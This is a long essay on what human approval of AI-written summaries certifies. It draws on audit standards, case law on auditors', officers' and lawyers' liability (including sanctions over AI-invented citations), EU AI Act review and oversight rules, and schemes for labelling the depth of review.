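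This is a good reply to the objection that AI output is too unlike a set of accounts, but it doesn't remove the problem of criteria, which Brown calls the central gap. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), who borrow from business accounting to design an assessment of AI systems in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, also criticize many existing approaches for lacking concrete standards. Brown concedes that an AI system's outputs vary from run to run, which makes it hard to say how many an auditor should examine. This matters less for a single summary, because its text is as fixed as a balance sheet once the agent has written it. Brown also concedes that few people combine assurance skills with technical knowledge. An approver needs a similar combination, since ISAE 3000 expects competence both in gathering evidence and in the subject itself, and a hospital pharmacist, for example,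 may be competent only in the subject.

Brown thinks audits are credible partly because the auditor is independent, and Kim and colleagues chose outside assessors to limit conflicts of interest. They would also let insiders use the method to assess and improve their own systems, but they expect those assessments to be less impartial and trustworthy. Neither argument supports treating an analyst's approval of their own summary as assurance.

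Brown and Kim and colleagues also write about whole AI systems, where auditors can spread the cost of an audit over every output. This suggests a partial answer to the problem of volume. An outside practitioner could examine the agent and its automated checks once, on a large sample of summaries, and report how often material errors get through. The approver would then have evidence for the inherent and control risks, which were invented in the example above, and could decide how much to check each time. The report would go out of date, because a conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period that the practitioner examined. It also couldn't show whether the particular summary being approved contains a material error.

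## What people who sign are liable for

An approver who writes "I compared 47 of the 120 claims with the original documents" makes a statement that somebody may later challenge in court. Judges and legislators have worked out in some detail what auditors, company officers and lawyers commit themselves to by signing. Their rules mostly protect investors, lenders and courts from paid professionals, so they apply only by analogy to an employee who approves an AI summary.

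### Auditors and the people who rely on them

In January 1924 Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, hired the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. to certify its balance sheet. The auditors knew that Stern would show it to lenders and supplied 32 numbered copies. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but Stern was insolvent. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on one copy when it lent Stern money, and Stern went bankrupt within a year. A jury awarded Ultramares about $187,600 for the auditors' negligence.

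Writing for New York's highest court in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) accepted that the audit was careless but threw out the award. The auditors owed a duty of care to their client, Stern. If they owed the same duty to everyone who might see the balance sheet, one "thoughtless slip or blunder" could bring claims of any size from any number of strangers. The same court had earlier let a buyer of beans sue public weighers who certified the wrong weight, but there the seller had ordered the certificate for that particular buyer.

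The lenders could still sue for fraud, which Cardozo said included "the pretense of knowledge when knowledge there is none". The auditors had certified as a fact that the balance sheet agreed with Stern's books, and had given their opinion that it showed a true picture of the business. If the factual statement was false, they could be liable even if they had believed it. To challenge the opinion, Ultramares had to show that the auditors did not genuinely hold it, which a jury could infer from gross negligence.

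The largest error was an entry of about $706,000 for fictitious sales, which a Stern employee had written into the ledger by hand. A junior accountant included it in the totals and planned to check it later, but a jury could find that nobody ever did. The auditors replied that they had examined a sample of about 200 invoices, but they didn't claim the sample included any of the 17 behind the fictitious sales. Cardozo thought sampling was probably adequate for entries made in the normal way, but not for a late addition that nobody had traced to the underlying records. The partners also couldn't escape liability by blaming their staff. The court ordered a new trial on the fraud claim.

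English law limits the duty of care in a similar way. Caparo Industries took over Fidelity after buying shares in reliance on accounts that showed a pre-tax profit of about £1.3 million. It sued the auditors for negligence, alleging that Fidelity had actually lost more than £400,000. In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords ruled that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care over its share purchases, even as an existing shareholder. A person who makes a careless statement is liable for someone else's financial loss only if they knew who would receive the statement and for what specific purpose, and the recipient relied on it. Parliament required company audits to help shareholders exercise their rights at general meetings, not to help anyone choose investments. The judges assumed that the facts Caparo alleged were true, so they never ruled on whether the audit was careless.

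American states have set different limits on auditors' liability to people who are not their clients. From 1983, auditors in New Jersey owed a duty to anyone they should reasonably have expected to receive the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose. As Judge Russell (1998) explains in *First Indemnity of America Insurance v. Letters, Meylers & Co*, the legislature replaced that rule in 1995. An accountant there now owes a duty to a non-client only after learning who that person is and which transaction they have in mind, and acknowledging to that person their intention to rely on the work. In a ruling reproduced in *Economic Harm*, Massachusetts judges also refused to protect every foreseeable reader, partly because the client controls who sees the report.

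Under this reasoning, an approver who names the committee that will use an AI summary and the decision it will inform makes the approval more useful, but also makes it easier for the committee to show that the approver owed it a duty. Someone who approves a summary for a public website may owe its thousands of readers only honesty.

### Section 11 and the defence of reasonable investigation

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a material misstatement or omission in a registration statement, the document a company files before selling securities to the public. They can sue everyone who signed the statement, the company's directors, the underwriters, and any accountant or other expert who consented to be named as having certified part of it. An expert is liable only for that part. Investors don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

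The company has no defence based on care, but the others can escape liability by proving that they were careful enough. For the parts that no expert certified, a director must have investigated reasonably and, as a result, had good grounds to believe that the text was true and omitted nothing material. The accountant must meet the same test for the accounts. For those accounts, a director need only prove that they did not think the accounts were wrong and had no reasonable ground to think so. The standard of reasonableness is the care a prudent person would take in managing their own property.

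A director can rely on the accountant because the accountant has agreed to answer for the accounts. An AI agent can't do that, so by the same logic an approver who relies on its summary would have to investigate it, and could not just point to the absence of warning signs. Because the director's defence extends to omissions, the approver would need to trace some material from the documents to the summary, as well as vouch the summary's claims against the documents.

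### When "reviewed by a human" could mislead

Omnicare, a pharmacy company, wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued under Section 11. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. An opinion can still be false if the speaker doesn't hold it, or if it contains a false fact, as in "our TVs are the sharpest because we use a patented technology" when there is no patent.

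An opinion can also mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about how they formed it. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that states "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. Investors know the belief could be wrong, but they expect it to rest on some meaningful legal inquiry. They would also have grounds for complaint if the company's lawyers had advised the opposite. But the company needn't mention that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues approved. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply this test.

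"Reviewed by a human" is a statement of fact, and it is false if nobody opened the summary. If the approver read the summary once for tone and never looked at the source documents, the label is literally true, but a reader of a formal report would probably assume that someone had compared the summary with its sources. Omitting how the review was done makes the label misleading under the reasoning in *Omnicare*.

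How much checking readers expect behind a statement depends on its detail and context. Kagan observed that "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests a closer investigation than "I believe we have enough supply". Likewise, "all doses reviewed" implies more checking than "reviewed", and "reviewed" implies more in a prospectus than in a team's chat channel. An approver need not list every passing doubt, but it would be hard to defend leaving out a pharmacist's warning that the doses looked wrong.

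Justice Antonin Scalia objected that people who rely on an expert also rely on the expert's judgement of how much to investigate. He feared that disappointed investors would blame every wrong opinion on an inadequate inquiry. His objection is reasonable when readers know who the expert is and have grounds to trust their judgement, but much weaker for an unnamed "human" whose competence nobody can assess. Kagan answered that a company can protect itself by disclosing the basis for its opinion or making clear how tentative it is. An approver could do the same by stating how many claims they checked. *Omnicare* concerned registration statements, but the Court found similar principles in the general law of misrepresentation.

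In a later case, shareholders of the insurer AmTrust sued its auditor, BDO, for stating that its audit had followed PCAOB standards. According to King & Spalding's Auditor Liability Bulletin, they alleged that BDO partners had signed working papers without reviewing them. A federal appeals court first dismissed the claim because the shareholders had not linked the poor audit to any particular error in the accounts. It reversed itself in October 2024, after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) argued that investors care whether an audit took place as described even if the accounts are correct.

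The Supreme Court declined to hear BDO's appeal in October 2025, according to the American Bar Association's *Accounting Firms Face Increased Exposure to Securities Fraud Claims after Supreme Court* (2025). BDO (2025) had complained that the ruling made any false statement of compliance automatically material, but the American Bar Association notes that the appeals court did not expressly go that far, and that investors suing for fraud must still prove a guilty state of mind, reliance and loss. Even so, an approver who falsely claims to have followed a review procedure could not rely on the summary's accuracy as a defence.

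### Is a review safer to sign than an audit?

US law treats audits and reviews differently in registration statements. An accountant who reviews a company's unaudited interim figures is not liable under Section 11 for the review report, though the company remains liable for the figures. The accountant's exemption is in Rule 436, *Consents required in special cases*. To qualify, the report must describe the review procedures, state that they are substantially less than an audit, and give no opinion on the accounts as a whole. PwC's sample prospectus wording includes a statement that investors should restrict their reliance on such a report because the work was limited.

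Judge Russell reached a similar result under the general law of negligence. An insurer had guaranteed a building contractor's work after receiving accounts that the contractor's accountants had reviewed but not audited. The contractor went bankrupt, and the insurer sued the accountants. Russell ruled against the insurer because the first page of the accountants' report described the limited procedures and gave no audit opinion, so they could not reasonably have foreseen that an outsider would treat the report as an audit. An appeal court agreed in 1999, according to i-law's *Limit to accountants' liability*.

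Accountants who clearly describe their work as limited can still be liable for doing it badly. In a 2022 Alberta case, Robert Mewburn read an investment firm's reviewed accounts and asked the accountant responsible whether he had noticed any impropriety. The accountant had not, and Mewburn recommended the investment to his sister, who put $1 million into what turned out to be a Ponzi scheme. According to McLennan Ross' *Accountants Negligent In Review Engagement Of Ponzi Scheme* (2023), the court found the accountants negligent because they had not considered whether the firm was likely to recover the money it was owed, despite clear signs of trouble.

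The Alberta accountants pointed to a disclaimer restricting the report to the firm's directors, the tax authorities and a bank. The court rejected the defence, partly because the accountants had addressed the report to the shareholders, including the Mewburns. In a case summarised by the Auditor Liability Bulletin, an appeal court ruled that even an accountant hired only for compilation and tax work can be liable for staying silent about a fraud they discover.

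These cases support describing a limited check precisely, but an approver who writes "spot check only" and then ignores a glaring contradiction should expect little protection from those words. The wording also has to fit how the summary is used, so "for internal use" will give little protection if the approver sends the summary to a customer.

### Company officers and certificates from below

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 302 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no material misstatement or misleading omission and presents the company's finances fairly.

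An executive who avoided learning anything could easily make a promise "based on my knowledge." Section 302 therefore also makes the officers certify that they are responsible for the company's controls, have designed those controls so that material information reaches the officers, and have evaluated whether the controls work. They must report serious weaknesses in the controls, and any fraud involving managers or others with a significant role in them, to the auditors and the board's audit committee. The head of a department that publishes AI summaries could give a comparable certificate, vouching for the checking process and for having tested it, without reading every summary.

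Section 906 adds criminal penalties. An officer who certifies that a report complies with the securities laws and fairly presents the company's finances, knowing that it does not, faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the false certification is wilful, the maximum is 20 years and $5 million. Carelessness is not enough for a conviction, and it can be hard to prove that an officer knew. Richard Scrushy, the head of HealthSouth and the first chief executive to stand trial under the provision, was acquitted in 2005, although several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud.

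In many large companies, the two officers collect signed statements from divisional heads and finance managers before signing themselves, though neither section requires this. The statements can reveal problems that only someone close to the work would know about, and they give the officers evidence that they asked. They are worth much less if each manager signs because the person below has signed. A department head would have very little reason to trust ten certificates from reviewers who each skimmed a summary.

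### Lawyers who sign AI-written filings

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every written motion. By presenting the motion, the lawyer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments have a proper basis and its factual claims have or are likely to have supporting evidence. Sincere belief is no defence if the lawyer made no reasonable inquiry, although some courts require bad faith when the judge, rather than the other side, raises the matter.

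The signer can't delegate this duty. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court said that by signing, a lawyer tells the court that he "personally has applied his own judgment". It held that the rule then in force let judges penalise only the individual signer. A 1993 amendment made law firms jointly responsible in all but exceptional circumstances.

Courts have applied these principles to AI-written filings. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawyer used an AI tool to prepare a motion, and eight of the nine cases it cited did not exist. Two other lawyers had allowed their names to be signed to the motion without reading it. The federal court in Wyoming fined the drafter $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined each of the other two $1,000. The court therefore treated signing without reading as an offence in itself, but a less serious one than inserting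 the false citations.

Alabama federal judge Anna Manasco was harsher in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), using the court's inherent powers instead of Rule 11. One lawyer had added false citations from ChatGPT to two motions. Manasco reprimanded and disqualified three lawyers: the one who added the citations, the colleague who had drafted the motions, and the head of their practice group, whose name was in the signature block but who had not checked the citations. She spared their firm because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent such misuse.

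The English High Court took up the same problem in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which it heard together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the second case, 18 of 45 citations were to cases that did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI tools. The judges ruled that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they did the research themselves or received it from someone else. They compared this to a lawyer's responsibility for the work of a trainee.

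The court referred both lawyers to their professional regulators. It treated contempt of court as a more serious matter that depends on whether the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true. The court also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that courts would ask in future whether they had done so.

### The regimes compared

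| Signer | What the signer asserts | To whom the duty is owed | State of mind required | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor, sued for negligence | An opinion on the accounts, formed with professional care | The client and, depending on the place, certain known readers | Carelessness | Reasonable care, or no duty to this reader |
| Auditor, sued for fraud under *Ultramares* | Knowledge of the facts certified and genuine belief in the opinion | Anyone the client was expected to show the report to | Knowing falsehood, claimed knowledge that the auditor lacked, or no genuine belief | For an opinion, genuine belief |
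| Signer or expert under Section 11 | The text is true and omits nothing material | Buyers of the securities | None | Reasonable investigation and belief, with a lighter test for another expert's part |
| Officer under Section 302 | The report is accurate as far as the officer knows, and the officer has evaluated the controls | Investors, mainly through the SEC | Knowledge, for the statement about accuracy | No knowledge of the error, and a true account of the controls |
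| Officer under Section 906 | The report complies with the law and is fair | The public, through prosecutors | Knowledge that it does not | No such knowledge |
| US lawyer under Rule 11 | The filing has a proper basis, after reasonable inquiry | The court | Usually carelessness, sometimes bad faith | Reasonable inquiry |
| English lawyer after *Ayinde* | The authorities cited are genuine | The court | Carelessness for professional discipline, more for contempt | Proper checking |

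Rule 11 is probably the closest match for AI summaries, because a lawyer often signs text that someone else wrote and is judged on the inquiry behind it. But a lawyer's opponent has an incentive to check the citations, and did so in several of these cases, while a committee that receives an AI summary usually has no opponent to check it. Section 906 fits badly because if approvers were liable only for errors they knew about, they would be safest reading as little as possible.

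### Does liability make reviewers more careful?

The case for holding signers liable is that people take more care when they bear the losses from their mistakes. Suppose an extra hour of checking costs $100 and lowers the chance of a $50,000 loss by one percentage point. The hour prevents $500 of expected loss, but an approver who would bear none of that loss has no financial reason to do the extra checking. Liability also gives people who can't check a text properly a reason to refuse to sign it, and the organisation learns from these refusals that it needs more reviewers or fewer summaries.

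In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. An approver who has eight summaries a day and an hour for each is in this position, taking the blame for not having read the documents while the employer saves the cost of having them read.

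An approver can refuse to sign, but a junior employee who may lose their job for slowing the queue is in a much weaker position to refuse than a company director. Section 11 protects a director who resigns before the registration statement takes effect and disclaims responsibility in writing to the company and the SEC.

A better reply is to hold the organisation liable as well. Cardozo held the audit partners responsible for their junior's work, Rule 11 usually makes the firm share the penalty, and a company sued under Section 11 can't use its own care as a defence. These rules put pressure on the people who decide how much time a reviewer gets. *Johnson v. Dunn* shows the limit of this reply, because the court sanctioned individual lawyers but not their firm, although those lawyers could have checked the citations themselves.

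Courts can also adjust the standard to the reviewer's circumstances. The committee that revised Rule 11 in 1983 noted that what counts as a reasonable inquiry may depend on how much time the signer had. This is fair to the reviewer, but readers then have no remedy unless the organisation pays.

It is also unclear how much the threat of liability makes people more careful. Judge Manasco disqualified the Alabama lawyers partly because earlier fines and embarrassment had not stopped others from filing invented citations. That is evidence that small penalties don't deter well, but it is weak evidence against liability in general, because nobody counts the filings that lawyers checked for fear of a penalty.

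It is probably fairest to hold approvers personally responsible for what they say they did, since even an overworked approver can avoid writing "I checked all 120 claims" after checking ten. The organisation that set the workload should be mainly liable for errors an approver misses, unless the approver ignored an obvious warning.

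## Rules and schemes that define human review of AI content

Courts mostly decide how far a signature could be relied on after something has gone wrong. Regulators and researchers have begun to define human review of AI output in advance. Some set a minimum standard, and others grade review on a scale. Few of these definitions were written for summaries, but several would change what an approver has to do or record.

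### When published AI text needs no label in the EU

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to label text as AI-generated or manipulated if they generate or alter it with AI and publish it to inform people about matters of public interest. The label is not required if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

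The Commission explains the exception in paragraphs 133 to 138 of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). It published the official text on 20 July 2026 on its page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

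Text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated readers can access it. The Commission's examples include a newspaper website's AI-generated summary of an article about a town council's decision, and an AI-altered report for investors on a listed company's website. The rule does not cover internal documents, a consultant's advice to a client, or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it. The summary of 60 documents that an analyst prepares for a committee would therefore need no label or review under Article 50(4) unless somebody put it on a public website.

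The Commission defines human review as "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief actually exercises the authority to approve, change or reject the text based on its substance. Spelling and grammar checks don't count, and neither do automated reviews, merely having an editorial policy, or quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the content. For example, the Commission says AI-written articles need a label if a second AI system edits them and a person then checks the grammar.

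Someone who read the agent's summary once for tone, or who clicked "approve" because the automated citation check had found no problems, would fail this test. The Commission doesn't say how many claims a reviewer must check, so it is unclear whether an approver who compared 47 of the 120 claims with the documents would pass. The requirement to fact-check "the accuracy of the content" fits a check of the whole text better than a check of a sample. But the Commission lets publishers point to professional standards to show that they comply, and newspaper editors ordinarily verify the names, figures and quotations in an article without checking uncontroversial background.

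Fact-checking goes further than vouching, because a claim can match its source exactly and still be false. The guidelines also mention the trustworthiness of sources as part of editorial control. They don't mention omissions. An "examination of the substance" might include checking for what is missing, but none of the examples requires it.

The rule on later changes is stricter and closer to audit practice. If an AI system modifies, supplements or reformulates a text after editorial sign-off, the publisher must treat the result as AI-generated. The Commission narrows this slightly by writing that any "substantive" intervention voids the exception, so an automated spelling correction probably doesn't count, but a rewrite for a mobile app would probably need a new review. A publisher whose software rewrites headlines or shortens articles overnight may therefore lose the exception without anyone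 in the newsroom noticing.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. An individual, an editorial board or a company can hold it. The public should be able to find the holder's contact details easily, for instance in a website's terms and conditions. These details may identify a function instead of a person, which is weaker than a named sign-off because readers learn where to complain but not who looked at the article.

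Under the EU's approach, AI text that passes human review needs no label, so readers learn nothing about the review. An unlabelled article might be a journalist's own work, an AI text that an expert checked line by line, or an AI text whose publisher is breaking the law. Assurance practitioners, by contrast, attach a report describing their work. A reasonable argument for the EU's approach is that the origin of a text matters less once someone takes legal responsibility for it. Newspapers have long printed agency copy on that basis. The argument is more convincing for a newspaper with a corrections desk than for a company that has never published news, and in both cases it depends on the review having happened.

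### A policy on file, but no record of each review

Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. The Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026 and describes it as voluntary in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The Commission warns that companies that don't sign have to prove compliance another way and may receive more requests for information.

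Commitment 4 of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues) covers human review. Media companies that already follow editorial standards may rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a policy that gives the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and an overview of the organisational measures and staff devoted to review. The policy should be proportionate to the company's size. According to the code, this "does not entail having to document individual instances" of review, though signatories may record more about a review if they wish.

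An auditor working under ISAE 3000, by contrast, needs a file that an experienced outsider could follow. Under the code, a publisher that reviewed an AI-written article for two hours and one that reviewed it for ten seconds can hold identical records. An inspector could see that a control exists on paper and judge whether it is well designed, but would have little evidence of whether it was applied to a particular article. The code therefore fits awkwardly with the guidelines, because an editorial policy alone can't satisfy the legal condition, yet a policy is most of the documentation the code calls for.

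An inspector can use the staffing overview to check whether reviewers have enough time for their work. Suppose a website publishes 280 AI-written articles a day and has two reviewers who each work seven hours. That leaves three minutes per article, even if the reviewers do nothing else, and an inspector could reasonably question whether they can check the facts in that time. Auditors would recognise this as an analytical procedure. It can expose an impossible workload, but not confirm that reviewers with enough time used it well.

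Requiring a file on every article could reveal journalists' sources and would add work for small publishers. Bontcheva and colleagues state that Commitment 4 must not affect source protection or editorial independence. But a short record could give just the version, the reviewer, the date and a sentence on what the reviewer compared with what. It would take perhaps a minute to write and would not have to name a confidential source. Companies outside the media have no newsroom tradition to rely on, so leaving out even this much seems hard for them to justify.

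### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A tool that only summarises policy papers would usually fall outside it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the article's term for the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

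An authority can check that a provider put a warning about automation bias in the manual or on the screen, but it can hardly check whether an overseer was aware of that bias during a review. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds the awareness requirement difficult to enforce. It also criticises the Act for concentrating on providers and paying too little attention to design and working context as causes of the bias. A provider's warning doesn't reduce the workload if a deployer (the organisation using the system) gives one person 400 cases a day.

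However, Article 14 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting in which people use it. Providers may meet the oversight duty partly by identifying measures for the deployer to carry out, which could include a limit on cases per hour.

The Act sets stricter rules for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. Separate verification matters because the second check adds less if the person doing it already knows that someone else has confirmed the match.

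These requirements do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The legislators cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Most high-risk systems on the market by those dates will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

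### Meaningful involvement under data protection law

Data protection law instead addresses whether a person really took part in a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid this rule just by having an employee click on every result. Human oversight must be meaningful, not a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. They should also consider all the relevant data.

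An official who decides a disability claim from an AI summary, without opening the claimant's file, may have full authority to grant the claim but has considered only the data that the agent selected. It is doubtful whether that is enough. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A summary that ends by recommending refusal somewhat resembles such a score, while a neutral chronology of medical appointments does not. The ruling could therefore be read to cover summaries that recommend an outcome, but this would extend it well beyond credit scores and is not settled law.

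Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in making it.

For an approver, this test is most useful for checking whether the reviewer has the power to reject the content. A reviewer who can't reject a summary, or can do so only by missing a deadline, fails the test however carefully they read. The test is much less informative about accuracy, because an official's involvement can be meaningful even if they read the whole file, think hard, and still overlook the wrong date in paragraph 9.

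### Separating how a text was made from how it was checked

Most disclosures about AI use concern who or what wrote the words. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, gives review a scale of its own:

- E0: nobody reviewed the text.
- E1: only software reviewed it.
- E2: a person reviewed selected parts or selected aspects.
- E3: a person reviewed all of it.
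- E4: it went through several stages of validation or an independent check, for example by an expert in the subject.

A second scale runs from G0, for text written without generative AI, to G5, for text from a structured, multi-step process. The two scales are independent, so a paragraph generated from a single short prompt may still have had a thorough review. Further scales cover editing, the purpose of using AI, who controlled the process, and traceability, so a text might carry the code F4, G4, E3, I4, C2, T3. Authors can apply the codes to a whole document or to a single paragraph.

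The E levels are an improvement on the label "AI-assisted". An organisation could mark the dosage section of a summary E4 and the background E2, much as a practitioner can give different levels of assurance on different parts of a report. However, the levels measure how much of the text a person covered and give little information about what they compared it with. Reading all 120 claims for tone scores E2 because it is a review of one aspect, but checking 47 claims against the original documents also scores E2. Someone who reads the entire summary attentively without opening a source could claim E3.

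An AI system drafted much of Xexéo's own article over a long conversation. Xexéo grades the article E3 because a human fully reviewed its "conceptual structure and main claims", but E3 requires review of the entire segment. The article's traceability is also graded T2 in one place and T3 in another. The slip is trivial, but comparing the codes would have caught it, and a reader who sees E3 may well assume that someone had compared them.

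The traceability scale doesn't fill the gap, since it mostly covers prompts, model versions and drafts. A text could have a complete, verifiable production history without any record of what the reviewer did. Xexéo acknowledges that extra scales bring fatigue and false precision, and calls for tests of whether different people would assign the same codes. Until someone runs those tests, an E-code is best treated as the author's own description of the review.

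### Labelling the reviewers: the audit of OpenAI's proofs

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An internal model found the proofs, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised the results in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined what human reviewers added, using 18 reports, one to three for each of the ten chapters.

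Lean determines whether a proof establishes the statement typed into it. People still have to confirm that this statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript, and that the theorem supports OpenAI's claims about it. Similarly, software may correctly report that document 12 supports a claim in an AI summary, even though the summary's wording is broader than the version the software tested.

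Sienicki and Sienicki use three labels for the reports. H means that a person wrote the report and disclosed no material help from generative AI. HA means that a person wrote the report with such help. AH means that AI produced or led the analysis, and a human reviewer independently checked it, adopted it and took responsibility for it. Where the archive doesn't show which label fits, they assign none, because a writer may have used AI without disclosing it.

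An AH report is derived content that a person has signed off on. The label shows that somebody took responsibility for the content, but not how thoroughly they checked it. None of the labels measures the depth of review, so an H report by a hurried specialist could be worth less than an AH report by a careful one.

Separate notes on the scope of each report describe the depth of the review. One reviewer of the first chapter recalculated its central constant, about 0.604, but did not claim to have rederived every estimate. Sienicki and Sienicki also separate four outcomes: a confirmed error, an unresolved gap in the proof, an omission from the exposition that a reader could fill in, and incomplete verification. Incomplete verification, which is much like an auditor's scope limitation, applies to the eighth chapter, where one reviewer asked for minor revisions and another for major ones because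 parts of the written argument were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki report both opinions instead of averaging them. Their overall finding, that no confirmed substantive error in a principal result survives in the reports, has the negative form of a limited assurance conclusion.

In the sixth chapter, the reviewers made the mistake. An early audit reported that a formula had success and failure the wrong way round. Someone then checked the typeset manuscript and found a bar over one symbol, which changed "success" to "failure". Software had dropped the bar while extracting text from the PDF. The reviewers withdrew the objection and kept a public explanation. Their reasoning was sound for the formula they had seen, but anyone who checks AI summaries against automatically extracted text without opening the original can make the same mistake.

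Sienicki and Sienicki took part in that sixth-chapter audit, organised the wider project, and declare that they are not independent of the reports they assess. They also used generative AI in preparing the article. For future reports, they propose a standard header listing the exact version, a file checksum, the date, the reviewer's expertise, the scope of checking, any AI assistance and the unresolved points. The same header would work for an AI summary with almost no change beyond adding the reviewer's name.

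### AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits of companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) takes its vocabulary directly from accounting. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

AAL-1, "limited assurance", takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor tests a particular system mainly from the outside and relies heavily on the company's statements. At AAL-2, "moderate assurance", the auditor spends months gathering direct evidence, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's own tests. AAL-3 involves years of continuous access to the whole company. An AAL-4 audit should detect even a well-funded attempt to deceive the auditors, with enough confidence to support an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for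 AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for leading AI companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

ISAE 3000 and the AALs both use the word "limited", but its meaning differs somewhat between them. ISAE 3000 leaves the amount of work to the practitioner, whereas the AALs specify the access, duration and methods. The AALs rise mainly with the auditor's ability to detect when a company is hiding something. Brundage and colleagues concede that work at AAL-1 wouldn't qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

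A company's AAL also doesn't apply to the individual texts its model writes. The company might pass an AAL-3 audit of its safety practices while its model leaves a fatal accident out of a summary.

Two features of Brundage and colleagues' scheme are still worth borrowing for human sign-off. For each level, the scheme lists what an audit cannot detect, such as undisclosed training runs at AAL-2. An approver could similarly write, "This check would not find omissions from documents I did not read." Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which is a broader version of the Commission's rule on changes after sign-off.

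### From every case to a weekly sample

An organisation could also start with full review and relax it as an AI system builds up a record. For example, if a system prescribed acne creams without a doctor's visit, a physician could approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and then check only a weekly sample.

Only the first stage is a sign-off. In the later stages, the patient may already be using the cream when the physician reviews the case, so the review protects future patients more than the current one. Similarly, auditors test a control and then rely on it. Prior knowledge justifies their lighter review of half-year accounts, and the first 500 cases are meant to provide similar knowledge here.

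If the physician examines all 500 cases and finds no serious error, there is good evidence (at the usual 95 per cent level) that the true rate of serious errors is below about 0.6 per cent. After 100 cases without a serious error, the limit is about 3 per cent. Both figures assume that the physician recognises every error and that later patients resemble the early ones. A rate of 0.6 per cent would still mean 60 bad prescriptions in every 10,000, which may be tolerable for acne cream but would not be for blood thinners.

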